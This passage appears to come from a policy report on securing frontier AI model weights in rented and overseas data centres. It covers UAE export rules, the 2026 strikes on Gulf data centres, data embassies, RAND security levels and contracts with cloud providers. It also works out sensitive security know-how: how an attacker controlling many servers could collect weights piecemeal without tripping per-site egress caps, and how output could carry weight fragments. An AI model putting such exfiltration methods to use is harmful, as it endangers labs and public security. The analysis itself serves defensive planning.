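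Microsoft received its export licences earlier and says they require strong cybersecurity and national security safeguards. Its agreement with G42, in which it invested $1.5 billion, also requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards on matters such as physical security, export controls and customer checks. Microsoft's description doesn't cover who may enter a server hall or repair a machine.

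In July 2026 the Commerce Department removed the need for a licence for many buyers. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows these to receive advanced chips without one:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again.
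- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The rule sets no terms on guards, staff nationality or the storage of weights. The department assesses new applicants case by case on national security, foreign policy and their record of complying with export law. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, write that approval doesn't override the separate restrictions on dangerous users and uses. The change may still weaken security, because the government used to attach its safeguards to licences, which approved companies no longer need for new chips. Unpublished agreements between the two governments may fill the gap.

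The rule also affects how much harm a theft could do. Whoever steals weights needs chips to run them on, and the UAE government can now import those directly.

The US government has published more detailed terms for China, a country it trusts much less. According to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter seeking a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 there must describe the buyer's physical security. If the buyer rents out computers, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't pass weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. These terms are meant to control what Chinese companies do with American chips, not to protect an American lab's model, but they show that export approvals can set conditions on both physical security and the transfer of weights.

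### How US rules treat weights stored abroad

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to put the weights of advanced closed models under US export control. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, unless the developer had published the weights or the model was weaker than the best one with public weights. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send their own weights to any country not under an arms embargo. OpenAI could therefore probably have kept its weights in Abu Dhabi, but it would have had to meet the rule's security requirements.

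The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements. Many accounts, including Woodward and Rogoyski's, call this a rescission. According to an article on Mondaq, the announcement did not formally repeal the rule and left older chip controls in force. The practical effect for weights is the same, since nobody enforces the conditions and the government has not replaced them.

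The Commerce Department can still send a company an individual letter, as it did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to get licences for its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the order covered even transfers to foreigners within a country. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees for the more specialised model, and the more widely used one returned to international users on 1 July. If a lab with weights in the Gulf received such a letter, it might have to stop foreign technicians from handling the weights, or remove them, within days.

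No general rule now seems to stop an American lab from storing its best weights in the Gulf, or to require a minimum level of security if it does. IAPS wants governments to create a security standard for AI data centres that they could write into export requirements.

### The attacks of 2026

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in its UAE region at once.

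AWS said the strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply (Fortune, 2026), and banking and payments went down (Kahn, 2026). AWS's services in the region were still not back to normal in September. By then Iran's armed forces had released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map.

These were attacks on availability. A drone that wrecks a server destroys one copy of the weights, and the lab has others. War could still make theft easier. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reports that some developers of data centres in the region changed their in-person work rules because of the danger. A half-empty building with broken doors, damaged drives and hurried repair crews is harder to guard. Nobody has reported a theft of this kind.

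Some defences against bombing make the weights harder to protect from theft. The Straits Times, citing six people familiar with the plans, reports that the UAE is likely to spread the rest of the campus over several sites and is considering underground buildings, interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Using several sites would keep more of the service running after an attack, but a lab that used them all would have more copies of its weights to guard. Air defences would also make the lab depend on the host's armed forces to protect its weights from Iran, although those forces are among the few organisations that could enter the site and take them.

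### Could a treaty keep the host out?

A data embassy is a site that holds one state's data in another state's territory, under a treaty that gives it protections like those of a diplomatic mission. Estonia signed the first such agreement with Luxembourg in 2017. Estonia keeps backups of critical state databases in a Luxembourg government data centre so that the state can keep working if an attack disables its systems at home. Luxembourg officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent.

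Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, released for consultation in April 2025, would extend the idea to commercial computing through three types of hub. A foreign government would use the first itself, a company would run the second under an agreement with a foreign government, and a provider in Saudi Arabia would use the third to host customers' data under a chosen foreign country's law.

The benefit to a lab would be legal. A Saudi court could not simply order the operator to hand over a model, and the operator would have grounds to refuse an official who asked. This would not help the lab detect a secret search, and it would be worth having only if the government kept its treaties. Physical embassies have the same weakness. In 1979 Iran's government let militants hold the American embassy in Tehran, despite a treaty that obliged it to protect the building.

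Estonia's example also fits model weights poorly. Luxembourg is in the EU and NATO with Estonia and has little reason to want Estonia's land register, whereas many governments would like a copy of a frontier model. Estonia can keep a backup encrypted until the backup is needed, but a model cannot stay encrypted while it is serving users. A hub under American law would also leave the weights exposed to the US government's powers over the operator. OpenAI's announcement of Stargate UAE mentions no special legal status of this kind.

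### The case for building there and the case against

Companies go to the Gulf largely because they can build there quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million over its life. If the war delayed Emirati projects by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall from first to sixth of the ten countries they compare. They do not count the theft of weights as a cost, so a company that chose sites this way would leave that risk out of its comparison.

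Supporters also argue that the arrangement serves American interests. In exchange for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. Middle East Eye reported a plan to send most of the chips, 400,000, to projects that American companies manage in the UAE, and 100,000 directly to G42. Fortune (2025) reported that the Emirati ambassador in Washington called the deal a new "Gold Standard" for securing AI models and chips. OpenAI presents Stargate UAE as a way to give allies access to AI that they might otherwise get elsewhere.

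Critics reply that whoever hosts the machines gains power over their owners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build most of the world's AI capacity together, because they expect host countries to shape who controls AI and how people use it. IAPS considers AI data centres outside the West "especially vulnerable" to attack. G42's links with Chinese companies are another concern. In January 2024 the chairman of a US House committee asked the Commerce Department to investigate them, and G42 then said it had sold its Chinese investments.

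American operators protect well against G42's own staff and managers, who would have to get past OpenAI and Oracle to reach a server. They protect less well against a state that can question those companies' local employees. Cutting ties with China closes some routes for Chinese spies, but Chinese hackers have also broken into American networks, so the risk of an intruder may not depend much on the country. The risk from the host state does depend on the country, and the US can reduce that risk only indirectly, such as by threatening to withhold chips. It will have a chance to use that threat when G42's approval expires in April 2027.

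## What does a lab commit itself to by trusting or distrusting its provider?

A lab that trusts its cloud provider can sell its model quickly and almost anywhere, but it can honestly claim to protect the weights only against people outside the provider. If it excludes the provider, it has to guard its own machines and limit what leaves them so tightly that it could hardly serve the public. The largest labs are somewhere in between. They are leasing more data centres directly, and some also rent from direct rivals.

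### One lab and three choices

Suppose a lab with 400 employees has a finished model with 1 terabyte of weights and rents machines from a hyperscaler that builds its own models. The table lists what the lab would have to do if it trusts the provider and if it doesn't. It draws on RAND's levels and the SL5 draft, though neither groups its requirements this way.

| | Provider trusted | Provider trusted in part | Provider excluded |
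|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | The provider's key service holds them | The lab holds them elsewhere and releases them only to machines it has checked | The lab holds them and keeps no way to recover a lost key |
| Machines | Ordinary rented machines | Machines that no other customer shares, with protected chips from a different company | A separate room or building with the lab's own guards |
| Staff | The provider vets its own | The provider vets its own to the lab's standard and sends the lab the access records | The lab vets or escorts everyone who enters, including repair crews |
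| Contracts | Standard terms, audit reports and damages | Extra duties to report break-ins, say where maintenance staff work, and destroy all copies at the end | Mainly a lease for space, power and cooling |
| Regions | Wherever the provider sells | A short list that the lab approves | One or two sites, probably in the lab's home country |
| Resale through the provider's platform | Yes | Only if the lab runs the service, or only for weaker models | No |

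A lab that trusts its provider still has to secure its own accounts. RAND cites a Google Cloud finding that weak passwords account for nearly half of security incidents on customers' accounts. If the lab secures its accounts well, it can say that it protects its weights against outsiders and relies on the provider to control the provider's own staff. But it can't say that nobody at the provider has read the weights, because it knows only what the provider tells it.

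Partial trust takes more negotiation, and limiting resale is probably the most expensive part. At SL3, RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights, and that the lab fix the number of copies in advance and keep them in a few centrally managed locations. A provider that sells the model to its own customers would normally start more copies when demand rises, in whichever region needs them. The lab would have to cap the number of copies and turn customers away when demand exceeded what those copies could serve.

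The contract also has to leave the provider little discretion over whether to report break-ins. IAPS recounts that OpenAI didn't notify the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. A provider could make a similar judgement about a breach of a customer's data and not tell the customer.

A lab that partly trusts its cloud provider can claim protection against an intruder or a single rogue employee at the provider, but not against the provider's management or a secret court order. The lab should say which of these threats its claim covers, because Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage teams led to a dispute over whether its cloud providers' own teams counted.

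Excluding the provider would change how the lab is staffed and run. RAND's SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people, a quarter of this lab's workforce. At least ten need hands-on experience with state hackers, and some must be able to find unknown software flaws. Any change to the code that handles the weights should wait at least 24 hours so that several people have a chance to block it. At SL5, the lab must follow its security rules even during an outage.

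In return, the lab could claim that the provider can't read its weights in storage or on an isolated site that the lab guards. It couldn't honestly claim the same for a model that serves the public from the provider's building, because people with physical access can defeat the protected chips now on sale.

### How many tokens could leave the building?

RAND offers its SL4 cap on outgoing data, 5 per cent of the weights' size a year, only as an example and wants more research on the right threshold. For the imagined lab, the sum is short:

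1. Five per cent of 1 terabyte is 50 gigabytes a year.
2. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the site may send out about 1.6 kilobytes a second.
3. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At about four bytes each, the limit is some 400 tokens a second.

This figure covers everything the site sends to all customers combined. The true figure would be lower, because every message also carries addressing data and the lab needs some of the allowance for its own monitoring.

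RAND suggests limiting how fast any one login can use a model, giving 100 tokens a second as an example. Four customers at that speed would use up the site's allowance. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its service produced about 168 billion output tokens in one day in early 2025, or nearly 2 million a second, on fewer than 300 servers. Under the site allowance, that traffic would need almost 5,000 separate sites.

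Today's largest services are probably much bigger. Forlini puts Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $11.6 billion. If half of that came from output tokens priced at $100 per million, Anthropic was sending out roughly 7 million tokens a second. At a lower price, the same revenue would mean more tokens.

In its advice on SL3, RAND warns that a thief may not need the whole file. A copy that keeps only four bits of each weight can still work well, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to give dangerous capabilities if the model consists of many specialised parts. RAND therefore advises labs to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. This would further reduce the allowance for the imagined lab's site, to about 40 tokens a second.

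RAND allows a protected site to be as small as one device. A server with eight recent accelerators has enough memory for a 1-terabyte model, so the lab could count each server as a separate site. With 5,000 servers, it could output about 2 million tokens a second and match DeepSeek's traffic, though each server would be idle most of the time.

But the cap would then do much less to stop a theft, because the 5,000 servers together could send out 250 terabytes a year, 250 times the size of the model. An attacker who controlled all of them could take a different piece from each and collect the complete weights in about a day and a half, without any server going over its limit. An intruder with one server would still need 20 years. The smaller sites therefore help against someone who breaks into a single machine, but not against a provider's administrators, who may be able to reach every machine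 at once.

In a rented hall, the provider usually installs the cables and can therefore replace them, so the cap constrains the provider only if the lab controls and guards the network equipment.

The lab might get round the problem by capping only the output it can't reproduce. If it reruns a request and gets exactly the same answer, the first answer can't have had a piece of the weights hidden in it. The lab would need spare computing capacity and a trusted place to do the checking.

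As it stands, the cap suits a closed research site, whose few users need little output, far better than a public service.

### Leasing a building instead of a cloud

Labs have been trying to gain more control over the data centres they use, though mostly for reasons of cost and capacity. Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in November in sites in Texas and New York, which Fluidstack is building to Anthropic's requirements. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that Anthropic was in early talks to lease up to a gigawatt of capacity from a developer majority-owned by the investment firm Apollo, as part of an effort to rely less on cloud providers.

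Anthropic will own very little of its computing infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) found that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Its chip leases run for five years, so it can change chips fairly often, but some of its power agreements commit it to the same suppliers for 20 years.

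OpenAI also wanted its own sites. DIGITIMES (2026) reports that lenders balked at financing a company that was losing money, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI now prefers to lease. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. In Milam County, Texas, OpenAI supplies the design for a campus that SB Energy builds and operates. OpenAI and the investor SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy, Tom's Hardware reports.

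Controlling a building's design helps a lab with security even if the lab doesn't own the building. IAPS points out that including protections from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only way. The lab can ask for separate rooms and two locked doors on every route to the machines.

But moving out of a hyperscaler's cloud replaces one outside company with several:

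- **Landlords.** Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC will own new American sites for Anthropic. GIC is the Singaporean government's investment fund, so a foreign state will have a stake in the buildings. Singapore is friendly to the United States and there is no sign that GIC will have any part in running them, but RAND's SL4 would have Anthropic examine this kind of relationship.
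- **Builders.** They have the same chances to tamper with the site as at Stargate UAE.
- **Chip makers.** A lab with its own building still relies on their firmware. Foundation for American Innovation notes that there are few suppliers of AI hardware, which leaves buyers with little leverage. RAND gives an old example of what a supplier can do. American and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, which sold encryption machines to other governments, and weakened the machines.
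- **Power and cooling companies.** In the breach of the American retailer Target, attackers first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor and used its access to get into Target's network.

None of these companies necessarily gets a login to the lab's servers, whereas a cloud provider runs the software underneath them. Leasing machines directly is therefore safer for the lab if it manages them itself. If it pays a partner to do so, the partner's administrators have much the same access as Amazon's would.

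### Several providers, some of them rivals

Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and Forlini reports that it spent years building software to move work between their different chips. OpenAI has added Amazon and Google to its suppliers, according to DIGITIMES. Using several providers protects a lab if one of them raises prices or switches off its machines. But it also makes the weights harder to keep secret, because a thief needs only one copy and can target the provider with the weakest security. The imagined lab would have to renegotiate the whole middle column of the table with each company, and its public claim could be no stronger than the weakest of those contracts.

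It is now common for AI companies to rent computing capacity from rivals. Forlini values Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Google rents about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, according to the company filing quoted in Robonomics's *SpaceX*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) describes talks between Anthropic and Meta, another competitor.

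Besides the theft of its weights, a lab that rents computing capacity risks losing access to the machines. Either side can end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the filing text that Willison (2026) reproduces. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has also said that the company reserves the right to reclaim the capacity, depending on how the customer's AI behaves (Willison quotes the post). A lab in this position might hesitate to accuse its provider of a security failure, or to insist on an inspection, if it couldn't find other machines within three months.

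The provider also has a lot to lose. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX makes more than half its money from Anthropic and Google. A proven theft of weights would put that income at risk, which is a better reason to trust SpaceX's management than anything in its public security documents. This reason is weaker for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose income comes from many more customers.

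### The case for trusting, and what it leaves out

The best argument for the imagined lab to trust its provider is that the provider is better at security. RAND expects extremely well-resourced organisations to gain the most from adding their own protections. A lab of 400 people running its own data centre, key service and guards could easily end up with worse protection against criminals, the most likely attackers.

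Excluding a provider also delays a lab and loses it customers. Before the SpaceX deal, Anthropic was so short of machines that it counted use during busy hours more heavily against subscribers' limits (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about two dollars for each dollar it spent on computing, so refusing machines on security grounds would have been expensive. If protected hardware slowed everything by 10 per cent, replacing the lost capacity would have cost it more than $500 million that quarter. However, Fortune (2026) estimates that labs pay cloud companies a margin of over 30 per cent, so a lab that can finance its own sites might save money by leaving.

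These are good arguments about the chance of a theft, but they address its consequences much less. If a provider's security fails, several customers' models may be stolen at once, and nobody can recall them. RAND gives a small-scale precedent from ordinary web hosting, where one compromised password at GoDaddy exposed the credentials of 1.2 million customers' WordPress accounts.

The companies that signed the contract also may not be the ones harmed by a breach. IAPS argues that private firms underinvest in security because they don't bear all the harm a breach does to national security and to others. The lab and the provider could agree on a level of protection that suits them both but is too low for everyone else. This matters little for a model that resembles ones anyone can download, but a great deal for one that could help people make biological weapons.

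The imagined lab can choose differently for different models. It could sell its older models through the provider's platform, serve its newest from dedicated machines with its own keys, and keep unreleased ones on a small isolated site, where a cap of 50 gigabytes a year is tolerable. Its public claims would then have to differ by model, because a company-wide promise would be true only if the least protected model met it.
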